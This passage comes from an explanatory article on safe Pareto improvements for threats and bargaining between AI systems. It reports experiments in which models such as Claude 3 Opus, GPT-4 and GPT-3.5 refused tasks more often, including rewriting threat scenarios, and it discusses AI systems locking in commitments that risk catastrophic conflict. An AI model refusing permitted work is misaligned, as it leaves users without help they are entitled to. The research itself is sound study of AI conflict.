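| Single prompt | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5 percentage points when the model reasons in writing; more than 10 when it does not | Large drop for some models |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model | Little or none |
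| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or none |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left replies to ordinary threats almost unchanged, but the single prompt altered them. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard tests of ability when given the single prompt, mostly because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores did not fall, but it became much more likely to refuse to say whether it agreed with various statements. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it had the fewest side effects.

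GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The researchers fine-tuned only this model, training it on 69 scenarios and testing it on the other 32. It did better when trained on its own earlier answers than when trained on answers from GPT-4, the stronger model.

The experiments tested only the target's behaviour, not whether real threateners would switch to burning money, because no scenario included a threatener who could choose between the two threats. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may need less help to follow the instructions. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer a threat of hostile advertising by running advertisements of its own. It is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future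 work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

### Getting agents to adopt the improvements

Even if a safe Pareto improvement would benefit everyone, the parties may fail to adopt it. According to DiGiovanni, AI systems or the people overseeing them might lock in commitments that rule it out, or act in ways that weaken the other side's incentive to agree.

In one example of a commitment race, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Yudkowsky's method would require each system to judge whether the other's demand is fair. A safe Pareto improvement could instead leave both demands in place and make the resulting conflict less destructive, but only if the systems' commitments allowed for it.

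DiGiovanni argues that safe Pareto improvements are an unusually robust way to prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems, particularly systems that can make credible commitments. They can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the parties to agree on what is fair. His agenda describes how the organisation he works with plans to address the obstacles to adopting them. The Center on Long-Term Risk aims to address worst-case risks from advanced AI, according to its *Research* page, which also lists a document by DiGiovanni with plans for the agenda in 2027.
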